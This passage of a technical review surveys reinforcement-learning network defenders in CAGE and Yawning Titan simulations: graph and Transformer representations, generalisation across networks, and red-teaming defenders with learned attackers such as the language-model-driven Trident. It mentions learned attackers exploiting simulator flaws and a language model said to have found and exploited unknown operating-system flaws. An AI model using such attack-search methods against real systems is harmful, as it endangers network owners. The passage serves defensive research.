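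A different response is to make each round cheaper. Palmer and colleagues use potential-based reward shaping, which gives a learner earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ(s) that rates how good a network state s is, for example minus the number of compromised hosts. When the network moves from s to s′, the learner receives an extra

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

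where γ is the discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. A defender that cleans a host is rewarded at once, instead of having to wait for the damage it prevented to show up in the score. Over an episode, the extra terms cancel except for the first and last. If Φ is zero at the end, they add up to −Φ(start), which no action can change. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* saves time in another way, by training a controller that narrows down the defender's possible actions before each choice.

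Instability is harder to remove, as Hammar and Stadler's third scenario shows, but it matters less if the designer saves policies during training. The designer can then test every saved defender against every saved attacker and deploy the policy, or mix of policies, with the best worst-case score. This protects against a bad final update, although the score doesn't account for attackers that never appeared in training.

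Learning attackers can also exploit flaws in the simulator instead of weaknesses in the defender. Emerson and colleagues found, for example, that the original CAGE 2 code misses exploits more often on certain hosts. A scripted attacker benefits from this only if its rules happen to lead it to those hosts, whereas a learning attacker tends to target them because doing so earns more reward. The defender then trains against a threat that exists only in the simulator. None of the defence experiments here measures how often this happens.

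Kunz and colleagues found that a simulator's rules can spoil an attacker's training. At first, an episode ended whenever the defender made too much of the network unavailable. An untrained defender did this constantly, so the attacker kept restarting and never practised the later stages of an attack. After training, the attacker scored only 6 points against the defender. This would have looked like an excellent defence if they had not also tested the attacker on an undefended network, where it scored 6 as well. When they let episodes continue past that point, the newly trained attacker scored 309.7 on the undefended network.

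Even a simulator without faults can reward an attacker for the wrong thing. In McDonald's game, the attacker gains a point whenever the defender restores a host, because the game counts every penalty to the defender as a gain for the attacker. A learning attacker can therefore raise its score by provoking needless restores. A saboteur might want to do that, but a thief trying to go unnoticed would not. A defender trained for the worst case may become too reluctant to restore hosts that a thief has compromised.

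One remedy is to restrict the attacker's actions and goals. CAESAR's attackers use actions that correspond to commands in Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulated attacks. In another project in the UK programme, the offensive security team at the telecoms company BT helped define five attack strategies, including taking the fastest route to a target and staying in a network long-term without detection, and the researchers turned these strategies into reward functions. Attackers trained with these rewards have so far learned to reach their targets on networks of ten nodes. Designers can also inspect the most damaging attacks, fix any simulator faults those attacks exploit, and train again.

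Scripted attackers are still useful alongside learning ones. They can encode methods that intruders are known to use, and the double-oracle method can include them in its first payoff matrix. Even if a learning attacker finds only unrealistic tricks, the defender still has to perform well against the known methods, because doing poorly against them would give the scripted attackers more weight in the next round.

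## The case that the representation of the network matters more than variety

Training on more networks helps only if the defender can use what those networks have in common. Several research groups doubt that the usual kind of defender can do this, because each new network changes the meaning or length of the host list the defender reads. On this view, researchers should change how the defender represents the network before they train it on more networks.

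### Three hosts in a different order

Suppose a network has a laptop, a file server and a database, numbered 1 to 3, and the defender observes one alert bit for each. Restoring the database after an alert is worthwhile, but restoring the laptop is not. In training, an alert on the database produces the observation 001, and the policy learns to respond with "restore host 3". An alert on the laptop produces 100, and the policy learns to do nothing. If the laptop and the database then swap numbers, an alert on the database produces 100, so the defender does nothing. An alert on the laptop produces 001, so the defender restores the laptop needlessly.

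Training on all six possible orders does not fix this. If alerts are equally common on all three machines, 100 now means an alert on the database only a third of the time, so the policy can only learn a compromise. Adding each host's role to its place in the list supplies the missing information. But the policy has separate input weights for each place, so it has to learn "restore a database that has an alert" separately for each of the three places. With 13 hosts, there are more than six billion possible orders. The three-host list also has no place for a fourth host.

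A policy can instead treat the hosts as a set and apply one function to each host's description. Suppose this function gives "restore" a score of 3 for a database with an alert, 0 for a file server without one and −1 for a laptop without one. The policy turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^score for each host by the sum of e^score over all hosts. The database's probability is then 94%, however the hosts are numbered. If a second laptop without an alert joins the network, the same function scores it, and the database's probability drops to 92%.

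This only works if the description of each host includes its type. If it contained only alert bits, the function would have to give the laptop and the database the same score. Adding information about connections helps, but isn't always enough to tell them apart. If the laptop connects to the file server and the file server connects to the database, the laptop and the database still look alike, and only the file server can be distinguished.

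Nyberg and Johnson (2024) point out in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* that in CAGE 2, only a host's position in the usual observation reveals which decoys it accepts, or that it is the attacker's permanent foothold. Their graph version of the observation discards the positions, so they also removed the defender's options to place decoys or act on the foothold. King and colleagues kept the decoys and built their graph from the simulator's more detailed output, which includes each host's operating system and open ports.

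### Attention over a list of hosts

One of the two main designs uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, apply it to a list of entities, which in their experiments are the network's nodes. The list can have any length. A small shared network first turns each node's features into a vector h. Each attention layer then updates every vector using all the others:

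αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d ), with qᵢ = W_q hᵢ and kⱼ = W_k hⱼ,

new hᵢ = hᵢ + sum over j of αᵢⱼ · W_v hⱼ.

Here qᵢ is node i's "query", kⱼ is node j's "key", and d is the number of entries in each. When qᵢ and kⱼ match, the weight αᵢⱼ is large, so node j strongly influences node i's new vector. Training sets the matrices W_q, W_k and W_v, which are the same for every node, so a computer network with more nodes needs no more parameters. Reordering the list only reorders the resulting vectors. The policy used by Symes Thompson and colleagues has two such layers, each followed by a small neural network that processes every vector separately.

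### Message passing on a graph

The other design also uses the connections between hosts. In each round of message passing, a host v combines its own vector with messages from its neighbours:

new h_v = φ( h_v, ⊕ over neighbours u of ψ(h_v, h_u) ).

The function ψ computes a message, ⊕ combines the messages regardless of their order, and φ produces the new vector. Training adjusts φ and ψ, which all hosts share. The defenders differ mainly in ⊕. King and colleagues average the neighbours' features, while Nyberg and Johnson take the largest value of each component. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* uses a weighted sum, with learned weights that have the same role as α above.

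To see how information spreads, suppose the laptop in the chain has an alert and a value of 1, and the other two hosts have a value of 0. In each round, every host adds half of its largest neighbour's value to its own. After one round, the file server has 0.5 and the database still has 0. After two rounds, the database has 0.25, so the policy can react to an intruder two steps away before any alert appears on the database.

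After k rounds, a host's vector contains information from hosts up to k connections away. More rounds extend this range, but too many make all the vectors alike, a problem called over-smoothing. King and colleagues use two rounds. To include information from further away, one version of their defender attaches a global vector, which summarises all the hosts, to each host's own vector. They compute this summary with an average or a maximum, because a sum can cause problems when the test network has many more hosts than the training network.

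### Choosing an action when the number of hosts varies

A policy that takes any number of hosts as input must also be able to act on any number of them. King and colleagues pass each host's vector through the same small network, which returns one score per type of action. They then apply softmax to all the scores together. With ten types of action, the same parameters produce 130 scores for 13 hosts and 140 for 14. To block or allow traffic between two subnets, the policy multiplies the two subnets' vectors component by component and scores the result.

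Nyberg and Johnson divide the decision in two. The policy first chooses a host v, then a command c using that host's vector:

π(v, c) = π₁(v) · π₂(c | v).

If the policy picks the file server with probability 0.8 and then chooses to restore it with probability 0.9, it restores the file server with probability 0.72.

The policy of Symes Thompson and colleagues also chooses a node and a type of action, but independently. It selects the node using a softmax over the match between each node's key and a query from an extra "defender" entity. A separate part of the policy selects the type of action. This is simpler to learn, but it can pair an action with the wrong node. If one node needs restoring, another needs strengthening, and the policy gives each node and each action a probability of 0.5, half of its choices will be mismatched.

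Dudman's method, TERLA (Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents), removes the choice of host from the policy. It uses a graph network to compress the observation into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the computer network. The policy then picks one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule finds the first host that fits the description. This prevents the policy from selecting a host that doesn't exist, but also from learning a better way to choose between two hosts with the same alerts.

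### The same varied training for two kinds of policy

Symes Thompson and colleagues tested the rival view most directly by giving the same varied training to a Transformer and to a plain neural network that reads a fixed list. They used Yawning Titan with random networks of 10, 20 or 40 nodes. In the "static" setting, a policy trained on one network, and only the attacker's entry point changed. In the "random" setting, it trained on a new network in every episode. The attacker followed the same rules throughout. Each policy trained with PPO for 10 million steps, with three training seeds for each combination of policy type, setting and network size.

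The defender could restore a node or make it less vulnerable. Its reward at each step was the share of nodes that the attacker did not control, so the maximum over a 100-step episode was 100. The paper presents the training results as curves:

| Policy | One network | A new network each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Rose quickly to near the maximum | Rose quickly to near the maximum |
| Plain network | Rose quickly, to slightly below the Transformer | Struggled to learn, with highly variable results at 10 nodes |

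On a single network, the plain policy's disadvantage shrank as the network grew, but with varied networks it did comparatively poorly at every size. Variety therefore made its training harder without giving it a general strategy.

The number of nodes never changed during a plain policy's training, so a lack of places in the list does not explain its failure. Its observation also included everything the Transformer received, which was each node's vulnerability and whether the attacker controlled it. Neither policy saw the connections between nodes. Both could use a simple rule such as "restore a compromised node", but the plain policy had to learn it separately for each place in the list. Symes Thompson and colleagues argue that this might take an impractical number of training steps. The plain policy did not benefit from variety in 10 million steps, but this does not show that a fixed-list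 policy *cannot* do so with more training.

The two policies also used different software and settings, and the Transformer's learning rate was about 17 times higher. Symes Thompson and colleagues did not search systematically for the best settings for either policy, so better tuning might narrow the gap. This matters less when comparing the plain policy's results with one network to its results with many, since it used the same settings for both.

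They then took three Transformers that had trained on varied networks, one for each size, and tested each on 1,000 random networks of every size:

| Nodes in training | Score on 10 nodes | Score on 20 nodes | Score on 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.84 | 96.28 | 97.59 |
| 20 | 93.76 | 96.23 | 95.50 |
| 40 | 92.85 | 96.25 | 97.60 |

Scores rise with network size mainly because the attacker can target only one node at a time, so scores are comparable only within a column. Most scores within a column are almost identical, and the policy trained on 10 nodes did as well on 40 nodes as the policy trained on 40. But the score of 95.50 is worse than it looks, because it means the attacker held an average of 1.8 of the 40 nodes, compared with just under 1 for the other two policies.

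The policy trained on 40 nodes averaged 92.85 on 10 nodes, but it scored 16.1 in its worst episode there, while neither of the other policies fell below 91. Its average and standard deviation are consistent with about ten scores that low in 1,000 episodes. The paper's text describes this policy's results as slightly less variable than those of the policy trained on 10 nodes, but the table gives standard deviations of 7.65 for this policy and 1.52 for the one trained on 10.

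### Graph defenders trained on one network

If representation matters more than variety, a suitable policy should transfer well even after training on a single network. King and colleagues tested this in Yawning Titan by training each defender on one random graph for 5 million steps, then running it ten times on each of 50 new graphs of the same size. A perfect score is 1, and scores can be negative because losing the whole network incurs a penalty.

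| Defender | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.168 |
| Graph network that feeds a fixed list | 0.425 | −0.133 | −0.097 |
| Graph network that scores each host | 0.268 | 0.544 | 0.931 |
| The same, with a global vector | 0.817 | 0.563 | 0.996 |
| Earlier graph design trained with DQN | 0.738 | −0.039 | −0.030 |

Representing the network as a graph is not enough on its own. The second defender uses message passing but then joins the hosts' vectors in a fixed order, and it did worse than the plain-list defender on the larger networks. The last defender does not depend on the order of hosts, but it also failed at 20 and 40 nodes. King and colleagues suspect the cause is its learning algorithm or its use of sums to summarise the network.

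The two most flexible designs did far better at 20 and 40 nodes, although the one without a global vector barely beat the fixed list at 10. Their best results came at 40 nodes. King and colleagues suggest that a larger graph gives the defender more varied observations, so it has to learn a more general policy. If they are right, variety still mattered, but some of it came from within a single network. The training graph may also have been a good one by chance.

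When all the hosts in CAGE 2 were reordered without retraining the defenders, the scores of the two flexible designs changed by less than 2%. The score of the defender that takes a fixed list as input fell to −1,950.72, close to the result of acting at random. On the original network, however, that defender scored best, at −57.30, compared with −60.14 for the flexible design with a global vector and −62.08 for the one without.

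Changes in network size were harder for the defenders to handle. Adding or removing one host usually made little difference, but removing an enterprise server hurt the design without a global vector. That defender rarely protected the user subnet, apparently because it could not compare hosts in distant parts of the network. Adding eight user machines hurt both designs.

Nyberg and Johnson measured how much performance a general policy loses compared with policies trained for each network. They made seven versions of the CAGE 2 network with 10 to 16 nodes. The original has 16 by their count, probably because their graph includes the routers. They trained each graph policy only on the 13-node version and, for comparison, trained a separate plain policy on each version. All the policies trained against Meander alone and were tested against both Meander and BLine.

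| Defender | Average total over seven networks | Episodes without any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best graph policy by total | −113 | 18% |
| Best graph policy by penalty-free episodes | −150 | 31% |
| Seven plain policies, one per network | −78 | 39% |
| Untrained plain policies | −2,104 | 0% |

These totals are not comparable with other CAGE 2 scores, because the defenders had no decoys. On networks they had not trained on, the graph policies kept most of the benefit of training, but the specialists were clearly better on average. There were exceptions, such as the 11-node network, where one graph policy avoided a penalty in half of its episodes and the seven-policy ensemble never did. Totals also varied widely between graph designs, from −113 to −270. Training a graph policy took about 40 minutes, against four for a plain one, so training all seven specialists took less time than training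 one graph policy. The graph policy saves training time only later, if the network keeps changing.

*An Attentive Graph Agent* reports a smaller loss. Its defender was trained on one CAGE 2 layout against Meander, then tested on versions with user machines added or removed. Its median score and the spread of its middle results were close to those of policies trained on each version. But it had more very bad episodes, in which the attacker disrupted the operational server, on networks that differed more from the original. The paper shows these results only as charts. The changes were also mild, because the subnet structure and the attacker stayed the same.

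That study also found that a graph can mislead, because CybORG sometimes produced connections that its own configuration file ruled out. The defender still worked, but the paper warns that relying on an expected layout can become a disadvantage when the real connections differ from it.

### Graph defenders in CAGE 4

King and colleagues entered KEEP in CAGE 4, where the hosts change every episode. KEEP uses their design with a global vector, which includes the mission phase. Each of its five defenders has its own policy, and the defenders exchange short messages about which subnets contain a compromised host. KEEP finished fifth, ahead of every other entry that did not rely on hand-written rules.

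*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares KEEP, which scored −193.68, with two fixed-list defenders, PPO (−597.28) and DQN (−606.20). The paper attributes the gap to the fixed lists. But KEEP also receives more detailed information about each host, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation. The paper's own defender reached −150.03 with a graph network and a planning method that looks several steps ahead in training, which shows that changing the representation is not the only way to improve.

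Dudman's results make the comparison even less certain. His fixed-list PPO defenders averaged −2,825 under the same test conditions, a penalty almost five times that of Li and colleagues' PPO defenders. Differences in training can therefore matter more than whether the network is represented as a list or a graph.

| Dudman's defenders | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 | 1,420 |
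| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 |
| Plain PPO, one policy per defender | −2,825 | 912 |
| TERLA, one policy per defender | −2,773 | 917 |
| TERLA, one policy shared by all five | −2,048 | 799 |

With a separate policy for each defender, TERLA did no better than plain PPO; the 52-point difference was well within the noise over 100 episodes. The score improved when one TERLA policy trained in all five parts of the network. TERLA's representation made this possible, whereas a plain policy couldn't be shared because its inputs and outputs differ from part to part. However, the shared policy also had about five times as much experience in the same number of episodes, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from additional practice.

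### Whether representation replaces variety

The representation of the network matters more than variety when the order of the hosts changes. A policy that ignores order treats every renumbering of a network as the same network, so training on more renumberings would add nothing. King and colleagues' reordering test confirms this. A policy that reads hosts as a fixed list would need an enormous number of training networks to get the same protection.

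For networks of a different size or shape, variety seems to need a suitable representation to work well. Graph defenders trained on a single network had useful but uneven results. More varied experience seems to have improved them further, as in TERLA's shared policy and in the CAESAR project, whose graph defenders did better on new networks after training on more topologies. Without a suitable representation, the same variety can be wasted, as it largely was on Symes Thompson and colleagues' plain policy. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* found a similar pattern among programs with the same varied training. One that replaced addresses with abstract descriptions coped much better with new addresses than those that used the addresses directly.

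Symes Thompson and colleagues trained some Transformers on one network and others on many, but tested only the second group on new network sizes. Their results therefore don't show how much variety adds once the representation is suitable.

### Why a new attacker is a different problem

A policy that ignores the order of hosts satisfies

π( σ(a) | σ(o) ) = π( a | o )

for every renumbering σ. If the hosts in observation o change places, the probabilities of the actions a change places with them. This guarantees the same average return on a renumbered network, provided that the attacker doesn't depend on the numbering either. It also covers an attacker that differs only in which of two interchangeable hosts it targets.

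But most new strategies produce alert sequences that are not renumberings of any seen in training, and the equation does not limit how badly the policy responds to those. Suppose the defender in the three-host network learned to restore the database only after an alert, and a new attacker can take the database without causing one. The defender will fail to respond, and because the guarantee applies to weaknesses too, any attack that beats this defender on one network will also beat it on every renumbering of that network.

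Nyberg and Johnson say that their representation doesn't address a change of attacker. They add that a policy using it might learn rules general enough to work against any attacker, but that a policy without it might too.

King and colleagues are more optimistic, crediting the graph for their defender's success against the slowed-down "sleepy" attackers, one of which had badly misled Cardiff's hierarchy. However, they ran that test with the version that feeds a fixed list, which did almost no better than random after they reordered the hosts. Its success therefore can't have come from ignoring host order. Using a single policy for both attackers is at least as likely an explanation. The sleepy attackers are also weaker than the originals, so the test doesn't show how the defender would handle a more capable opponent.

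In a harder test, King and colleagues trained each defender against only BLine or only Meander, then ran it against both. Against the attacker missing from training, the defenders did about as well as HPPO, the hierarchical defender from *Beyond CAGE*. Representing the network as a graph gave no clear advantage here, although the same family of defenders had a very large advantage when the hosts changed places. KEEP ignores host order, but its penalty still grew about sixfold when Rice and colleagues made CAGE 4's attacker faster and more persistent.

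## Does varied training protect against an attacker built to beat the defender?

CAGE 4 randomly selects new hosts and services for every episode, but its official attacker always follows the same script. A defender can therefore train on thousands of networks and still face only one attacker. Researchers can build an attacker in the simulator that has studied the defender, to estimate how much damage such an attacker could do.

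### Freezing the defender

To test how exploitable a defender is, the tester freezes it and searches for the attacker that does it the most damage. The search has to follow the simulator's rules. Masukawa and colleagues, for example, penalise any attacker that tries to look up hidden information, such as which services are decoys. The tester then freezes the attacker too and runs the two against each other in new episodes, because an attacker that looked strong during the search may only have been lucky.

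If â is the attacker that the search finds, and J is again the average return, then

min over a of J(π, a) ≤ J(π, â).

The defender may do far worse against some other attacker than against â, so the test can show that a defender is weak but not that it is strong.

### What Trident found

Masukawa and colleagues used their system, Trident, to run this test on four CAGE 4 defenders and one CyberWheel defender. A 7-billion-parameter language model proposes a complete strategy, the simulator plays it out against the frozen defender, and reinforcement learning makes the more successful strategies more likely. For comparison, they used PPO to train ordinary attackers that choose one action at a time. Each defender faced its own Trident attacker and its own PPO attacker. The CAGE 4 scores are averages over three runs of 500 episodes.

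| Defender | Ordinary script | PPO attacker | Trident attacker | Increase in penalty with Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202.34 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 | −849.85 | 541% |
| H-MARL, another variant | −940.87 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 | 138% |
| Five separate PPO policies | −171.09 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 | 903% |

KEEP's score against the ordinary script differs slightly from the published −193.68 because Masukawa and colleagues retrained it with the official code.

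Trident's attackers increased the four penalties by 628% on average. As with the CAGE 2 results, percentages depend heavily on the starting score. The weaker H-MARL variant lost 1,301 points and H-MARL Expert lost 717, but the variant's percentage increase is about a quarter of H-MARL Expert's. The defenders also kept some of their value. A team that does nothing scores about −6,600 against the ordinary script, roughly three times KEEP's penalty against Trident, and it might do even worse against Trident's attacker.

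The PPO attackers increased the CAGE 4 penalties by only 36% on average, although they trained for 4 million simulator steps, compared with 1.2 million for Trident's attackers. Against the weaker H-MARL variant, the PPO attacker did much less damage than the ordinary script, so PPO training failed to match an attacker that was already available. In CyberWheel, PPO did slightly better than Trident. The defender scored 4,574.59 against the ordinary script, 35.70 against Trident and −66.35 against the PPO attacker. A tester who relies on one search method may therefore miss the most damaging attacks, and the best method can differ between simulators.

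*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) provides a more extreme example of a failed search. It tested H-MARL Expert against two attackers, one that used a language model to plan and a PPO controller to act, and one that used a PPO controller alone. The combined attacker took over at least one host in all 200 test episodes. The PPO controller alone never did, because it had learned to repeat a single scouting action. Masukawa and colleagues' PPO attacker doubled the same defender's penalty, so this failure does not show that H-MARL Expert is unbeatable.

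Shaikh and colleagues designed the rewards for the combined attacker and did not retune them for PPO alone, which probably explains part of the failure. The combined attacker succeeded every time, but success meant taking over one host, which may do little damage. Rice and colleagues found that H-MARL Expert orders about 37 restores per episode against the ordinary scripted attacker, which suggests that this attacker often takes over hosts too.

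Repeated searches for a damaging attacker can give consistent results and still fall well short of the worst case. Trident's three training runs against H-MARL Expert produced attackers that reduced its score to −843, −856 and −850. In a separate experiment, Masukawa and colleagues removed the step in which their system corrects its own programming errors. Two of the three attackers did less damage, but the third reduced H-MARL Expert's score to −1,358, more than 500 points below the lowest score in the main runs.

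Masukawa and colleagues ran this kind of search on three data-centre GPUs, so it doesn't take a large laboratory. Each CAGE 4 attacker trained for only 2,400 episodes, compared with the 500,000 they give for KEEP's training. They also point to Claude Mythos, a much larger language model from Anthropic, which independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. However, an intruder would need a copy of the defender, or many chances to practise against it, to repeat Trident's search.

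### Stronger attackers and merely different ones

Trident's attackers may do some of their damage because they are stronger in general, not because they are tailored to one defender. Wrecker helps to separate these explanations because Rice and colleagues made it without any search, by changing the probabilities in the CAGE 4 script by hand. Against Wrecker, KEEP scored −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

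H-MARL Expert scored almost the same against Wrecker as against the Trident attacker that had trained against it (−849.85). KEEP scored nearly 1,000 points lower against Trident's attacker than against Wrecker, though the two studies used different copies of KEEP. Trident's attacker may therefore have exploited a weakness specific to KEEP, while in the main runs against H-MARL Expert it did no more damage than a generally stronger attacker.

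Trident's language model also did some damage before it had trained against any defender. It brought H-MARL Expert to −598.09, about two-thirds of the eventual loss, but KEEP only to −498.74, about one-sixth of the eventual loss. These scores leave out strategies that failed to run, so they somewhat overstate the untrained model's performance. Testing the attacker trained against KEEP on H-MARL Expert, and vice versa, would be a more direct check, but Masukawa and colleagues report no such test.

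Wrecker is faster and more disruptive than the ordinary script, and it also prefers to return to hosts already under root control. Rice and colleagues measured the effect of each change with a series of intermediate attackers:

| Attacker | Weight on returning to hosts under root control | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary script | No preference | −187.32 |
| Faster and more disruptive | No preference | −316.62 |
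| Faster and more disruptive | 4% | −325.11 |
| Faster and more disruptive | 16% | −539.17 |
| Faster and more disruptive | 32% | −773.08 |
| Faster and more disruptive | 48% | −928.16 |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1,115.65 |

KEEP lost 129 points to the attacker's speed and disruption alone. It lost the remaining 799 when the attacker also preferred hosts already under root control. KEEP's score falls steadily as this preference grows, with no sudden collapse when the attacker becomes unfamiliar.

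Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers that Masukawa and colleagues had written to generate training data for Trident. KEEP did better against seven of them than against the ordinary script. Six of the seven concentrate on zones in one half of the base's field network, and KEEP scored between −98.52 and −127.31 against them. The seventh adjusts its choices based on what has worked so far in the episode, and KEEP scored −165.87 against it. Adapting in this limited way evidently does not always make an attacker harder to stop.

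Only the eighth attacker, which tends to avoid hosts where it has often failed, was harder than the ordinary script. KEEP scored −205.66 against it, a drop of 18 points, but two evaluations of the same defender can differ by 15 points.

KEEP scores about −129 on average against these eight attackers. If they were the only unseen attackers in a test, KEEP's generalisation gap would be −187 − (−129) = −58, so it would seem to do better against new attackers than against the one it trained on. If Wrecker were the only unseen attacker, the gap would be 928.

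The same problem can affect training. Adding the seven easier attackers would increase variety but might give a defender less practice at limiting serious damage than the ordinary script alone would. The eight also may not be the hardest in Masukawa and colleagues' collection, because Rice and colleagues' published scores leave out two attackers that, like Wrecker, put extra weight on disrupting hosts.

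### Training KEEP against Wrecker

The simplest response to Wrecker is to add it to the defender's training. Rice and colleagues continued training the released version of KEEP against Wrecker in three runs with different training seeds. They did the same with the milder attacker that puts 32% of its weight on returning to hosts under root control. They evaluated each defender three times against the attacker it had just trained against and compared its average score with the original KEEP's.

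| Training seed | Change against Wrecker | Change against the 32% version |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | +72.4 | −52.1 |
| 1001 | +109.3 | +69.8 |
| 1002 | +25.5 | −124.2 |

All three runs against Wrecker produced an average gain, though the differences between them could be noise. Two of the three runs against the milder attacker made KEEP worse at stopping that attacker. The three evaluations of each defender trained against the milder attacker agreed on whether it had improved, so the difference came from the training run. A study with only one run could have concluded either that further training helps or that it harms.

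The gains against Wrecker were also small. The best run scored around −1,006, recovering about 12% of the 928 points that KEEP loses when Wrecker replaces the ordinary script.

These runs changed which attacker KEEP trained against but not the number of attackers, so they don't test variety. They show that training against a damaging attacker does not guarantee that the defender will learn to stop it. KEEP's earlier training against the ordinary script may have contributed to the problem by shaping how it behaved at the start of these runs. A defender that trained against Wrecker from the start, or for longer, might do better. Rice and colleagues also report no scores for the retrained defenders against the ordinary script, so any defender that improved against Wrecker may have become worse against the script.

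### Why the defenders might be failing

Masukawa and colleagues blame a lack of variety among attackers. That explanation would also fit the losses to RandomMeander in CAGE 2. But neither they nor Rice and colleagues trained a CAGE 4 defender on a mix of attackers and then searched for its weaknesses, so there is no direct evidence that variety would help.

The Trident results are also weaker evidence about *network* variety than CAGE 4's design suggests. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's official code trains on a single network layout. If Masukawa and colleagues left this unchanged when they retrained KEEP, they trained it without varied networks or varied attackers.

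Another possibility is that Wrecker is harder for any defender. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based defender that can see which hosts are compromised and restores them. It scored −274.88 against Wrecker. KEEP does better than that against the ordinary script, even without seeing which hosts are compromised. This supports the idea that Wrecker is harder, although a better defender than the rule-based one is possible. The rule-based defender still scored about 840 points better than KEEP against Wrecker, so a defender that knows where the attacker is can avoid most of the loss.

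KEEP doesn't have that knowledge, and its alerts are a poor substitute. Rice and colleagues kept a list of hosts that had raised an alert since the defender last cleaned them. Against Wrecker, a host on the list was compromised only 28% of the time, and hosts were on the list for less than half the time that the attacker controlled them.

They also let an automatic supervisor order up to 77 restores per episode on KEEP's behalf. The supervisor raised KEEP's score against Wrecker to −874.27 when given the true state of every host, and to −1,080.73 when given only the alerts. Both versions lost many orders because CAGE 4 ignores a new order while a defender is still carrying out its last one. A trained policy could probably use the alerts better than this supervisor, but missing information may still limit what any training can achieve.

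The problem may also be that defenders are trained to do best on average. If so, a wider mix of scripted attackers would change the defender's weaknesses without removing them, and only training against attackers that respond to the defender would make it less exploitable. The evidence for such training comes mainly from Czempin and Gleave's small games and from CAGE 2, so it doesn't show what would happen in CAGE 4. Masukawa and colleagues did not retrain any of the defenders that Trident beat, but they propose training attackers and defenders against each other as future work.

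### An experiment to separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations could be true. To separate them, researchers could train four defenders that differ only in their opponents:

| Defender | Attackers in training |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The ordinary script |
| Mixed | Ten scripted attackers, some easy and some hard, but no version of Wrecker |
| Specialist | Wrecker only |
| Adaptive | A pool of learning attackers |

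All four defenders would use the same kind of policy, face a new network in every episode and train for the same number of steps. Each would need several training seeds, because whether further training helped KEEP against the milder version of Wrecker depended on the seed. The researchers would then freeze the defenders and test them against the ordinary script, Wrecker, and new attackers found by a separate search for each defender, with at least two search methods.

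If the specialist also scores around −1,100 against Wrecker, lack of variety is not the main problem. Training another specialist that can see the true state of every host would then show how much of the loss comes from missing information. If the specialist does well and the mixed defender nearly matches it, the baseline failed mostly because its attackers lacked variety.

The mixed defender might do well against Wrecker but lose as much as the baseline to an attacker built to beat it. That would suggest training on a fixed mix had only replaced one weakness with another. If the adaptive defender lost much less to an attacker built to beat it, training against attackers that learn would be the better remedy.

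Running a new search for the strongest attacker against each defender is essential. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline scores −2,000 against the attacker built to beat it. The mixed defender scores −400 against that same attacker, but −1,900 against one found by a new search. Varied training then improves the worst case found by only 100 points, rather than the 1,600 suggested by testing both defenders against the first attacker.

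## What variety costs in training, and whether benchmarks can show its benefit

A defender that trains on many networks gets less practice on each one unless it trains for longer. Variety may therefore hurt performance at first even if it helps in the end, and researchers who stop training early could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. Even after enough training, the benefit can be hard to detect because benchmark scores vary a great deal by chance.

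### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a designer can afford 10,000 training episodes. A single network gets all of them, while 1,000 networks get ten each. How much this matters depends on how far practice on one network helps on the others. Let E be the number of episodes, N the number of networks, and s the value of an episode on another network compared with one on the same network. The effective practice on each network is then

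E/N + s · (E − E/N).

In an invented example, a defender falls short of the best possible score on a network by 1,000 divided by the square root of its effective practice. With 10,000 episodes, the shortfalls in points are:

| Training networks | Nothing carries over (s = 0) | A tenth carries over (s = 0.1) | Everything carries over (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 32 | 23 | 10 |
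| 100 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 31 | 10 |

If nothing carries over, the defender needs a million episodes to bring its shortfall on 100 networks back to 10 points. If even a tenth carries over, the shortfall soon levels off, and going from 100 networks to 1,000 adds only one more point. The value of s depends partly on how the defender represents the network. In Symes Thompson and colleagues' experiment, random networks hardly slowed the Transformer, but the policy with a fixed list struggled to learn.

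Variety can also make each update noisier. A batch of five episodes covers at most five networks, so with 1,000 training networks each one appears about once in 200 updates. An update that suits those five networks may make the defender worse on others, and training may not correct this for a long time. Scores also differ between networks for reasons unrelated to the defender's actions. If a batch contains several hard networks, PPO may lower the probability of good actions, unless its estimate of the expected return accounts for the difficulty.

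Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) suspected this problem when an algorithm called Rainbow failed to learn much on the varied game levels of Procgen, the benchmark they introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They split the training among eight parallel workers and averaged the workers' updates, which greatly improved the results. Another algorithm, PPO, was more consistent across the games.

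The evidence from CAGE 4 is less clear. KEEP's released training code generates 25 episodes for each update but learns from only five. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP on all 25, with a fifth as many updates so that it learned from the same total number of episodes. With one training seed, the final score improved from −316.72 to −254.45. With another, it fell from −218.71 to −224.07, a difference small enough to be noise. Larger batches may help, but two seeds are too few to be sure.

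The extra training that variety requires may also be limited. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) notes that training on more levels usually takes more interactions with the environment. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles, however, it reports that 1,000 levels are enough for similar scores on training levels and new ones. In many Procgen games, large sets of levels improved even the training scores. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a mix of easy and hard levels works as a curriculum. If so, an episode on a different level can improve the agent more than another episode on the same level, which corresponds to s above 1.

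### Costs that remain after long training

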